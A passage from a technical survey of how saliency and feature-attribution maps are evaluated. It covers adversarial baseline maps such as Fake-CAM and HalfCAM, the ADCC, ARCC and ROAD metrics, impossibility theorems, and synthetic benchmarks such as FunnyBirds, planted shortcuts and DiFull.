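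*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) randomised a whole network to test a hierarchical region method, and the maps degraded completely. The network was small and the images were synthetic, so the result may not carry over to photographs. Whether a method passes can also depend on the choice of regions. Zhang and colleagues found that LIME passed their faithfulness tests with one segmentation algorithm but failed at least one test with each of two others.

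### Maps that should fail

Deliberately uninformative maps can also test the measures. If a measure gives a good score to a map that contains no information about the model, a good score for a real map is weak evidence that the map is faithful.

Average drop, introduced in *Grad-CAM++* (2017), turned out to have this problem. The tester multiplies the image by the map, scaled from 0 to 1, so that irrelevant parts go dark. For each image, the drop is

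max(0, y − o) / y × 100

where y is the class score for the full image and o is the score for the darkened one. If the score falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the drop is 25%. The test averages this over many images, and lower is better. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM++ had an average drop of 36.8% and Grad-CAM 46.6%.

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, built a "Fake-CAM" that gives every pixel a 1 except for a 0 in the top left corner. CAM stands for class activation map, a weighted sum of a network's internal feature maps. Multiplying by Fake-CAM leaves the image almost untouched, so the score hardly drops. These are their results for VGG-16 on 50,000 images, in percent:

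| Map | Average drop (lower is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | ADCC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 66.4 | 11.1 | 19.6 | 53.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.9 | 8.8 | 36.6 | 75.7 |
| Score-CAM | 26.1 | 9.5 | 47.0 | 81.7 |
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 32.9 | 35.7 | 0.01 |

Fake-CAM easily wins on average drop. Deletion correctly puts it last, but on insertion it beats Grad-CAM and nearly matches Grad-CAM++.

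The last column is the measure that Poppi and colleagues propose instead, ADCC. It is the harmonic mean of three numbers between 0 and 1:

- **Coherency:** how well the map correlates with a new map computed on the darkened image.
- **1 − complexity:** complexity is in effect the map's average value, so this term rewards small maps.
- **1 − average drop.**

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is close to zero if any of its parts is. Fake-CAM has perfect coherency and almost no drop, but its complexity is nearly 1, the worst possible score, so its ADCC is close to zero. Complexity alone would be just as easy to game, since a map of zeros gets the best possible score. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) acknowledges the Fake-CAM problem and still uses ADCC among its main measures.

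### HalfCAM and a better measure

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, found that an uninformative map can score well on ADCC too. Their HalfCAM sets every pixel to 0.5 except for one 0 and one 1, which keep the other values at 0.5 when the map is rescaled. The classifier then receives the image at half brightness and can often still recognise it.

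The arithmetic shows why this works. HalfCAM is the same for every image, so its coherency is 1. Its complexity is 0.5. If the average drop is 10%, its ADCC is

3 / (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.9) = 0.73

which is close to the 0.757 that Grad-CAM++ scored on VGG-16. Domeniconi and colleagues tested HalfCAM, a map of random values and a map like Fake-CAM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. HalfCAM's average drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods.

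Their replacement, ARCC, keeps coherency and complexity but swaps average drop for a score based on ROAD, the removal test that fills gaps from neighbouring pixels. The tester removes 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant. The score is the average difference in class probability between the two orders. HalfCAM ranks almost all pixels equally, so its ROAD score should be close to zero. With a ROAD score of 0.02, its ARCC would be 3 / (1 + 2 + 50), or about 0.06. All three uninformative maps scored low on both ROAD and ARCC.

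ROAD uses only how the map ranks the pixels. When Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power 1/8, which turns 0.1 into 0.75, the ROAD score stayed at 0.71 while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

All three uninformative maps lack a large-scale pattern. A harder test would be a fixed bright disc in the centre, where photographers tend to put their subject. It would have a coherency of 1. If its complexity were 0.2 and its ROAD score 0.3, its ARCC would be 0.54, about the same as the best methods in the study scored on ResNet18.

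### Shapes on crowded backgrounds

To compare the measures against a known right answer, Domeniconi and colleagues made images of circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Each shape had a random colour, size, angle and position. All six classes shared the same backgrounds, so the networks couldn't use them to identify the class, and the test images used backgrounds not seen in training. The networks reached about 99% accuracy. The crowded backgrounds suit this test because a map that merely follows their many edges should score badly.

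They ran ten relevance methods on four networks and measured the cosine similarity between each map and the pixels of the shape. A good measure should agree with this similarity. ARCC agreed best and average drop worst. They repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds with removable parts. Its reference score partly reflects how the model's output changes when a part is removed. Average drop again came last, but ARCC and ROAD were about equal.

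ARCC's lead on the shapes may come partly from its bias toward small maps, since many of the shapes are small and cosine similarity penalises relevance outside them. The shapes are also an uncertain ground truth, because the networks must have used them but may not have used the whole of each one. If a network relied only on a square's corners, a faithful map would miss most of the square.

The study also introduces RefineCAM, which sharpens a map from an early layer by multiplying it, pixel by pixel, with the maps from all the deeper layers considered. This raised Grad-CAM++'s ARCC score from 0.37 to 0.51 on ResNet18 but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 on the transformer Swin-Tiny.

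A comparison within the study suggests that some of these gains have little to do with faithfulness. Domeniconi and colleagues combined the layers both by multiplying them and by taking their geometric mean, which is a root of the same product. Taking a root doesn't change the order of the pixels, so the ROAD score must be essentially the same. Yet plain multiplication had a higher ARCC for four of the five methods, including 0.63 against 0.57 for Grad-CAM++. The difference must come from coherency and complexity, since multiplication makes maps sparser, which raises ARCC even when the model used the whole image.

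## Does each decision have one correct relevance map?

Take a classifier that gives an image a score of 1 if region A or region B is visible, and 0 if neither is. In this image both are visible, so the score is 1. We know everything about this model, yet we can still draw three different relevance maps of its decision:

- Removing A alone leaves the score at 1 because B is still there, and the same is true of B. Each region gets 0.
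- Adding A alone to an empty image raises the score from 0 to 1, and so does adding B alone. Each region gets 1.
- The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the regions can appear. Each region raises the score in one of them, so each gets 1/2.

All three maps are correct because each measures something different about the model. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) calls them the full, pure and partial effects, and traces the difference to interactions between features. Here A and B each contribute 1 on their own, and their interaction contributes −1 because the second region adds nothing new. The pure effect leaves out the −1, the full effect includes all of it for each region, and the partial effect, here the Shapley value, splits it evenly between them.

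The Shapley map also fits a very different model, one that needs both regions:

| Question | Either region is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the score fall without this region? | 0 | 1 |
| How far does it rise with this region alone? | 1 | 0 |
| What is the region's Shapley value? | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Someone who sees only the Shapley values can't tell whether removing one region would change nothing or reduce the score to zero.

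In a trained model, a feature's relevance can even change sign depending on the question asked. Fumagalli and colleagues took a language model that rates film reviews and gave it the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". On its own, the word "but" lowered the rating. However, its Shapley value and full effect were both positive, probably because "but" softens "bad" when the other words are present.

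### Compared with what?

Relevance also depends on the reference input, which supplies the values that stand for "absent". Integrated Gradients uses the reference directly. For an input x and a reference r, the relevance of feature i is

(xᵢ − rᵢ) × (average gradient for feature i on the straight line from r to x)

Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the model f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the score is 1. The first two rows below are their examples, and the other two follow from the same formula.

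| Reference | Score at the reference | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

From (0, 0), the line runs through points (t, t), so the gradient for x₁, which equals x₂, averages 1/2. From (1, 0), x₁ never changes, so x₂ gets all the credit. From (−1, −1), the score is 1 at both ends, so there is no difference to explain. In every row, Shapley values computed with the same reference equal the values shown.

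For photographs, the usual reference is a black image. A black pixel then gets no relevance because xᵢ − rᵢ is zero, even if the classifier recognises a cat by its black fur. A white reference would likewise give white pixels no relevance.

In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) separate the effect of the reference from that of the path. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(r), so the reference sets the total and the path only divides it among the features. In the example, raising x₁ before x₂ gives scores of (0, 1), and the opposite order gives (1, 0).

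Several recent methods use a generative model to choose both a reference and a curved path. When Kavak and Wachinger replaced the curves with straight lines between the same endpoints, the maps scored about as well or better. Averaging over several random-noise references ranked first among 15 methods on 7 of 9 measures. This is a good reason to prefer noise to black as a default, but it doesn't show that noise is the one correct reference. Some of the measures were deletion and insertion scores, which need their own replacement rule.

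One can also fill in the missing features with values that usually accompany the visible ones. Fumagalli and colleagues tried this on artificial data with four strongly correlated features, where the target depended on only three of them. The fourth got as high a pure effect as the others because its value helps to predict theirs. This effect correctly describes what the feature reveals about the prediction, but it is misleading about what the model computes.

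### A theorem about small changes

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for an important group of methods, using a relevance map to predict what would happen if a feature changed can be no better than guessing. People often use maps this way. A loan applicant might conclude that a higher income would help, or a developer might conclude that the model ignores a watermark.

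The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the relevance scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the reference inputs. Linear, used here in an unusual sense, means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's relevance depends only on its own function. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. So do exact Owen values, because a feature in such a sum adds the same amount whichever other features are present. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME do not meet both conditions.

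There are two further assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and some reference values must lie outside the range of changes the user asks about. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Moderately sized neural networks usually meet this condition.

A model with one feature can illustrate the idea. The feature's current value is 0, its reference value is 1, and we want to know how changes of up to 0.2 would affect the output. All four models below output 0 at the current value.

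| Model | Behaviour between −0.2 and 0.2 | Output at the reference | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Stays at 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Q | Rises with the feature | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| R | Falls as the feature rises | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| S | Stays at 0 | 0.7 | −0.7 |

Completeness requires the relevance to equal the output at 0 minus the output at the reference, 1. A straight line from 0.2 to 1 can join any behaviour near 0 to any output at the reference, so you can't tell from the relevance how the function behaves near 0. For example, P, Q and R behave differently there but get the same relevance, and P and S get relevances of opposite sign even though they behave identically there. By linearity, the construction also applies to one feature among many.

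Formally, suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the map whether a model behaves in one way or another. Let the specificity be the rule's chance of being right about the worst model of the first kind, and the sensitivity its chance of being right about the worst model of the second kind. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss, which ignores the map, already reaches 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

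This is a worst-case result, and a typical model might be easier to read. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages over a simple family, f = ax² − x and its higher powers, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the feature's value is 1, the reference values average 0, and their squares average 0.6. The relevance is then 0.4a − 1, which is positive only if a is above 2.5. But the output rises with the feature as soon as a is above 0.5. For about 30% of these models, the relevance is negative although a slightly higher value would raise the output. (The general version in the paper omits the condition that the reference values average 0, but the proof needs it.)

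They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three small image collections, and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, so they provide little evidence about maps of whole regions.

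The models in the theorem's proof are sums of one function per feature, and all complete and linear methods produce the same map on such models. The theorem therefore doesn't show that methods must disagree, although Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof of this. The shared map correctly compares the input with the reference, and it fails only when someone uses it to predict the effect of small changes.

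The theorem does not cover every case. These maps do reveal the behaviour of a linear model, and gradients are reliable for small enough changes. One can also run the model on altered inputs instead of using a map. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, with over 90% probability, whether a 5% change to a ten-pixel watermark can move the output by more than 1%. This assumes that the output never changes faster than the input. It takes one run to find out what happens when the whole watermark turns black.

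### What the user already knows about the model

The faster a gradient can change, the smaller a change to the input must be for the gradient to predict its effect. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) develop this into a general theory for tabular data. They start with all the models a user considers possible and keep those that give the observed prediction. An explanation is informative if it narrows down how the remaining models could behave on a random sample of other inputs.

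If the user knows only that the model is differentiable, a gradient is uninformative, because the model can have any gradient at one point and do anything a short distance away. The gradient becomes informative if the user also knows a limit on its size and on how fast it changes. Similarly, Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees with a known maximum depth. Without such limits, more explanations don't help, because any finite number of them leaves the model's behavior just as unconstrained.

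The result for Shapley values is more surprising, because they reflect the model's outputs on inputs far from the one being explained. But they depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the original. A random new input almost never shares one, so a deep enough tree can produce arbitrary outputs there.

This standard is demanding because it counts only conclusions that are certain. A trained network is probably much less erratic than the most erratic function in its family, but Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic arguments to future work. They also point out that an explanation can be faithful without being informative, for example if it only repeats the model's output.

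*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, with the proof checked in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. When two features are strongly correlated, equally good models may rank them in opposite orders. Any single ranking that puts one feature ahead of the other then disagrees with one of the models. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to learn about the data from a model they will later retrain. It doesn't prevent anyone from explaining one fixed model, since two models that use different features should get different maps.

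### No map is best in every neighbourhood

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show that eight common methods, including LIME, occlusion, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, all fit a simple linear model to the network's behaviour on altered copies of the input. The methods differ in which copies they use, called the neighbourhood, and in how they measure the error.

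We can do the same for the classifier that needs only A or B. The simple model predicts the score as a constant plus the relevance of each visible region.

| Images to fit | Constant | Relevance of A and B | Largest error on any of the four images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image, and one region removed | 1 | 0 each | 1 (the empty image) |
| Empty image, and one region added | 0 | 1 each | 1 (the full image) |
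| All four images | 1/4 | 1/2 each | 1/4 |

The first two maps are exact in their own neighbourhoods but badly wrong outside them. The third, which has the same relevance scores as the Shapley map, is slightly wrong everywhere. Han and colleagues prove that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least as big as the best simple model's largest error over all inputs, which is 1/4 here. If the network is linear, that bound is zero and one map can be right everywhere.

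In their experiments, which included a network that predicts life expectancy, which methods did best depended on how the features were changed. LIME, occlusion and Integrated Gradients did best when features were set to zero, while gradients and SmoothGrad did best when noise was added.

### A map can still be wrong

Some maps can still be better than others, despite these results. Han and colleagues note that once the neighbourhood and the measure of error are fixed, there is a best explanation to compare a method's output with. For the model that needs only A or B, a map that gives A 0.8 and B 0.2 does not match the effect of removing one region, the effect of adding one region, or the Shapley values.

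*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares explanations to statistics such as the mean and the median, which summarise a complicated object in a few numbers. The mean and median of a set of incomes can differ even when both are correct, though a miscalculated mean or median is still wrong.

They add that, besides a precise formula, a user needs to know which ordinary question the number is meant to answer, and that "Which features are important?" is too vague. They contrast relevance maps with the theory of computation, where several independent definitions of "computable" turned out to be equivalent. Attempts to define "important" have instead produced maps that disagree, so the definitions can't all capture the same idea. By their standard, the effect of removing one region is easier to interpret than a Shapley value, which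 averages over situations that may never occur.

LRP is even harder to judge this way. Its rules specify how to divide relevance at each neuron, but not which input change the resulting map should predict the effect of. We can check whether a program applied the rules correctly, but we can't call the map faithful until someone specifies what it should be faithful to.

A map that correctly describes a model can look faulty if it is judged as a description of the data. Suppose one sensor measures a signal plus noise and another measures only the noise. A model that subtracts the second reading from the first recovers the signal. If the readings are 4 and 3, their contributions are 4 and −3, although the second sensor has no statistical association with the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressor variables and lists Shapley values, LIME, LRP and Integrated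 Gradients among the methods that give them relevance. Giving them relevance is a mistake only if the map is meant to describe the data rather than the model.

### The grouping is part of the question

If we merge A and B into one region, the three maps agree, because they differed only in how they divided the evidence that the two regions share. Removing the merged region lowers the score by 1, adding it to an empty image raises the score by 1, and its Shapley value is 1.

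The formulas of Fumagalli and colleagues show that, in general, a group's full and pure effects can differ only if the group interacts with features outside it. A tester can check for this with two extra runs per group, one with only that group removed and one with only that group visible. If the fall in the model's output in the first run differs from the rise in the second, the group's relevance depends on which question the map is meant to answer. If they match, the group may not interact with outside features, or several interactions may cancel out.

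Segmentation algorithms don't merge regions just because a classifier can use either one. If a classifier accepts either a horse or a source tag as evidence for "horse", a method that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour will keep the two separate, and the questions will still have different answers. Merging them by hand would give one answer for their total relevance but hide the fact that the classifier can predict "horse" without the horse.

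Two region maps with different segmentations can therefore both be right, just as the Owen values were right for different groupings of the same three regions. A fair comparison has to use the same reference and question as well as the same regions.

Grouping doesn't avoid the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, because they extend it to changes in several features at once. Adding up pixel scores can't help either, because the sum contains no new information. The theorem covers gradual changes, such as making a region slightly brighter, but not regions that can only be present or absent. Even so, the two models at the start of this section show that Shapley values can be just as ambiguous for such regions.

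Latent factors do vary gradually, so the theorem matters more for them. Suppose a factor that controls hair length has high positive relevance for a face classifier's "female" score. If the relevance is computed using Shapley values or Integrated Gradients with a code of zeros as the reference, it compares this face with a roughly average one. It doesn't show whether slightly longer hair would raise the score. Testing that requires changing the factor and running the classifier on the decoded face.

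## What can models and data with known answers show?

Cutting the beak out of a photograph of a bird leaves a hole, but a computer can render the same bird without a beak and leave no hole. Researchers can build a dataset of such images, measure how much a model's output changes when each part is removed, and score relevance maps against those measurements. The quantity being tested is explicit (the effect of removing a part), and the altered images resemble the model's training images.

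### Birds with removable parts

For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures of artificial birds. Each bird has a plain body with one of 4 kinds of beak, 3 of eyes, 4 of feet, 9 of tail and 6 of wings. Of the 2,592 possible combinations, 50 chosen at random serve as the species. Background objects, lighting and viewpoint vary from picture to picture.

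Some training pictures show birds with parts missing. A bird without a beak may fit several species, so its label divides the probability equally among all species that have the remaining parts. The network has therefore already been trained on pictures like those a tester creates by removing a part.

To score a map, the tester adds up the relevance inside each part. In an example from *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (2024), the beak gets 488 and the eyes 74. The tester then renders the bird five more times, each time without one part, and records how far the class score drops. The single-deletion score compares the two rankings:

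(1 + average rank correlation) / 2

If a map swaps the two most important parts and ranks the other three correctly, the rank correlation is 0.9 and the score is 0.95. Random rankings average 0.5. As with other region maps, adding up relevance favours large parts, such as wings, over small ones, such as eyes.

Another check allows for parts that can replace one another. Hesse and colleagues know which sets of parts are enough to identify each species, so they compare the parts that a map marks as important with each set and use the best match as the score. Suppose the beak and tail are enough to identify a species, and so are the wings and feet. A map that marks the beak and tail gets a full score even if the network used the wings and feet. An accurate network must use at least one sufficient set, but the check can't show which one.

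Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. Among the methods that work on any network, integrated gradients did best on average. Grad-CAM and RISE, which produce coarse maps, tended to miss parts. All the methods were weak on the single-deletion score. They usually found the important parts but didn't reliably show how important each one was. Hesse and colleagues suggest that either the methods are at fault or one number per part is too simple to describe what the network does.

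### Silhouettes, time series and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend this approach to other kinds of data. They define the importance of part j as

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

and apply it in three settings:

- **Silhouettes.** They reduce each bird to a white shape on black. Some species become indistinguishable without colour, which leaves 47. Removing a part turns its pixels black.
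- **Time series.** They trace the bird's outline and record each point's distance from the centre, which gives up to 1,251 values. To remove a part, they take it out of the picture and trace the outline again.
- **Tables.** Each input has three numbers between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01. "Removing" a number means lowering it by one step.

The silhouettes may be less natural than the original birds, because blackening an eye leaves a hole in the head, while a bird rendered without an eye would have a solid head. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also list the body as a sixth part, but Hesse and colleagues never remove it because the other parts would be unattached.

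The comparison covers nine methods, counting two versions of T-SHAP, which computes Shapley values for stretches of a time series. DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference input back through the network, and LORE learns decision rules from inputs similar to the one it explains. There are three measures of agreement with the measured importance:

- **Similarity:** scale both maps to add up to 1, take the smaller of the two values for each feature, and add these up. Identical maps score 1.
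- **AUC:** how well the map ranks important points above randomly drawn ones. Chance gives 0.5.
- **Kullback–Leibler divergence:** a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is 0 for identical maps and grows when the map gives little relevance to an important feature.

| Method | Similarity, silhouettes | AUC, silhouettes | Similarity, time series | Similarity, tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
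| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | – | 0.636 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | – | 0.386 | – |
| LORE | – | – | – | 0.784 |

On time series and tables, the divergence ranks the methods in the same order as similarity. On silhouettes, LIME comes last on similarity but first on the other two measures. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME's segmentation separates the bird from the background, which raises its AUC, but that LIME divides relevance poorly among the bird's parts.

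The similarity scores for silhouettes also look unreliable. For the gradient, the mean is 0.378 and the standard deviation is 0.427, which is very large for a score between 0 and 1 with that mean. With that much spread, at least a quarter of the images must have scored above 0.5, which is hard to reconcile with an AUC that stayed close to chance on nearly every image.

On time series, KernelSHAP treated every point as a separate feature and scored almost zero, while T-SHAP used windows covering a tenth of the series and did far better. Both methods estimate Shapley values, so the use of windows instead of single points probably explains much of the difference.

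### One case from the table

The labels in the table come from a known rule. The label is 1 if

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

and 0 otherwise. Take the input (1, 0.5, 0.5). The sum is 0.5 + 0.177 + 0.088 = 0.765, so the label is 1. For simplicity, suppose that the model returns this sum. We can then compare lowering a feature by one step with lowering it all the way to zero:

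| Feature | Drop for one step | Share | Drop to zero | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 0.00006 | 1% | 0.500 | 65% |
| x₂ = 0.5 | 0.00280 | 66% | 0.177 | 23% |
| x₃ = 0.5 | 0.00140 | 33% | 0.088 | 12% |

The sine curve is nearly flat at x₁ = 1, so a small step changes its value very little. x₁ is therefore almost irrelevant by the definition Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use, although it supplies nearly two thirds of the sum. A map with the exact contributions in the last column would have a similarity of only 0.01 + 0.23 + 0.12 = 0.36.

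Their network returns a probability instead of the sum, but x₁ still comes last if the probability rises smoothly with the sum. For most inputs, the measured importance is a tiny change in confidence, because one step rarely changes the label. With two features fixed, raising the third can change the label only once, so at most 1 in 101 of its values lies just above the change.

For such a small step, the drop is approximately the gradient times 0.01, so the gradient's similarity of 0.980 mostly confirms that the gradient predicts small changes. KernelSHAP's similarity of 0.601 is also unsurprising, because Shapley values here describe the change from a reference of zero rather than the effect of a small step. Three features have only eight subsets, so 25 samples should nearly always be enough to compute those values accurately.

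The experiment does have the practical advantage that nearly every altered input also occurs in the training data. There are only 101³, or about a million, possible inputs, and the dataset has about four million samples.

### Removing one part at a time is a method too

The formula for gⱼ is also the definition of occlusion. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues first present it as a common way to estimate importance and then use it as the truth. An occlusion map made with the same parts and the same replacement rule would therefore get a perfect score. This may also favor methods that resemble occlusion, such as RISE, which hides random stretches of the input and came first on time series.

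When either of two regions is enough for the model, as in the previous section's example, removing one region at a time gives both an importance of zero. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this method assumes that a simplified version of the model handles each part separately. They defend the assumption by arguing that relevance maps give each part a separate score anyway.

FunnyBirds contains much redundancy. If 50 species are drawn at random from the 2,592 possible combinations of parts, about two thirds will differ from every other species in at least two parts. Any four parts are enough to identify one of these species, and the network is trained to name it with full confidence. Removing any single part would therefore leave a perfect classifier's probability unchanged, so all five parts would have zero importance as measured by probability.

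Hesse and colleagues record the class score before it is converted into a probability, and this score can still fall. But the size of the drop may differ considerably between two networks that classify every bird equally well, because training does not determine how much spare evidence each part supplies.

Rendered birds allow a better test because a tester could run the network on all 32 combinations of each bird's five parts. The tester could use the 32 outputs to compute the effect of removing each part, the effect of adding it alone, and its Shapley value, as well as Owen values if parts are grouped (for example, the beak and eyes as "head"). The tester could then compare each map with the quantity it is meant to estimate, and check a nested explanation for both parts and groups.

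### Do the results carry over to larger models?

Hesse and colleagues found that the ranking of the methods changed from one network to another, even when the networks were tested on the same birds. A ranking from a small network on artificial data is therefore weak evidence about a large network on photographs. Zhang and colleagues also concede that synthetic tests can look primitive compared with real networks, and recommend them as a laboratory check before a method goes into use.

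In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) tested five methods on artificial and real tables. The AGOP-IxG method multiplies a filtered gradient by the input's distance from the average. The filter keeps only the directions in which the network's gradients were strong across the training data. On all three artificial datasets, each with 20 features, this method had the highest rank correlation with the truth. In ROAR tests on real data, it came last of the five on people's incomes and third on credit card data, though the scores had a spread of only about 2%. The change in rank may also come partly from the change in test, because ROAR tested an average ranking of the features, while the tests on artificial data used explanations of single predictions.

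The artificial ground truth is also doubtful, because Katakam derived it from the rule that generated the data rather than from the trained network. On the two nonlinear datasets, the networks had 100% training accuracy but only about 85% test accuracy, so they had memorised some random errors in the labels. They may have used the 14 or 15 meaningless features to memorise them. If so, a faithful map would give those features some relevance and score worse for it, while a filter that removes unusual gradients would hide that relevance and score better. Katakam leaves out misclassified examples for a related reason, but a network can also use meaningless features when it classifies an example correctly.

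### Planted shortcuts

A tester can also start with real photographs and add a shortcut, such as a watermark that appears only on pictures of one class. Even if the shortcut always matches the label, the network may not use it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) re-examines an earlier test with pictures of dogs and birds, in which the background always matched the label. A network trained on those pictures was accurate when given either the background or the animal alone, so a faithful map didn't have to highlight only the background. The paper raises a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), in which an object that always accompanies a scene is supposed to receive high relevance when a network classifies scenes. The network could ignore the object and use only the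 scene.

Their solution is to make the original content useless:

1. Take photographs of two bird species and give each photograph a new label by coin toss.
2. Add the shortcut to every photograph with the positive label.
3. Train a network and keep it only if its test accuracy is above 95%.

Without the shortcut, the expected accuracy is 50%, and the chance of guessing at least 190 of 200 test photographs correctly is less than 1 in 10⁴³. A network that passes must therefore use the shortcut.

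Zhou and colleagues trained 100 such networks with five kinds of shortcut: a watermark, blurring, noise, and changes in brightness or hue. About 70 passed. Ideally, all the relevance would fall in the altered region. SHAP came closest, placing 69% on average in regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would place 40%. None of the five methods consistently came near 100%.

The region has to include every place where a shortcut could appear. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, a network can use only the top edge, with an empty edge counting as evidence for the second class. A faithful map would then highlight the empty edge.

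Expecting 100% may still be too strict for some shortcuts. A network can tell whether a region is unusually bright by comparing it with the surrounding pixels. It then uses those pixels even though they have no association with the label, much as the model with two sensors used a reading of pure noise. A watermark is a safer test because the network can recognise its shape without such a comparison.

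In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) check whether a model relies on a shortcut by inserting it into new pictures that the model assigns to other classes and counting how often the answer switches to the shortcut's class. They treat a model as reliant if the answer switches in more than 85% of cases, and as normal if it switches in fewer than 10% for every shortcut they tested.

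The experiments used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. Relevance maps could reveal a hospital tag or a striped pattern if the tester already knew what to look for, but they were less effective for a blurred background. The maps also raised false alarms by highlighting shortcuts that the normal models did not rely on. Some of these alarms may be partly justified, because a tag can shift the class score without changing the answer, and the 10% limit applies only to changed answers.

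In a study with 200 participants, those who had not heard about possible shortcuts couldn't detect them with any of the explanations tested. A map explains one decision at a time, so even a perfectly faithful one is little help if the user sees only pictures without the tag.

Other studies refine the check:

- *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds the shortcut to a growing share of the training pictures, so that the classifier relies less and less on real concepts. The relevance that its own method gave to those concepts fell along with the classifier's accuracy on clean pictures, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. The relevance may have fallen partly because a weaker classifier gives lower scores.
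- *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies classifiers that take both an image and a text, and keeps only inputs on which the classifier demonstrably followed the shortcut. A marker in the image raised the image's average share of relevance from 39.6% to 74.9%. The samples were small, with at most 15 inputs per group.
- *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) plants words in texts. Some versions of popular methods that earlier work had dismissed as inferior were better at finding the planted words than the recommended ones.

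Planted shortcuts test whether a map can highlight one strong cue, usually a small and visible one. They are less informative about decisions that combine many weak cues, where it is harder to assign each cue the right share of relevance.

### Grids with cells that cannot matter

Another approach is to make certain parts of the input unable to affect the output. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, begin with an existing test that arranges four photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid. The map explains the score for one of the classes, and its result is

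positive relevance in that class's cell / positive relevance in the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform one scores 0.25. But the network processes the whole grid, so a dog in one corner can contribute to the score for another breed in the opposite corner. A faithful map may therefore highlight both dogs and lose points for it.

Rao and colleagues remove this ambiguity in a version called DiFull. They run each photograph separately through the network's convolutional layers and give each cell its own classifier output. Pixels in the other three cells can't influence that output, so any relevance assigned to them must be wrong. They also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class.

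Grad-CAM made this mistake because it averages gradients over the whole grid. Suppose one internal feature detects dogs and has an activation of 5 in both dog cells. Its gradient is 0.4 in the first dog's cell and zero in the other three cells, so the average is 0.1. Grad-CAM multiplies this average by the activation and gives each dog a relevance of 0.5. Multiplying the gradient by the activation in each cell separately would give the first dog 2 and the second dog 0.

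The tests used 2,000 maps per method on each of two networks, VGG11 and ResNet18. Gradient-based methods were nearly perfect on DiFull because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Occlusion also did well, since hiding a disconnected cell doesn't change the output. RISE did poorly because its random masks often hide pixels in several cells at once, so it assigns some relevance to disconnected pixels too.

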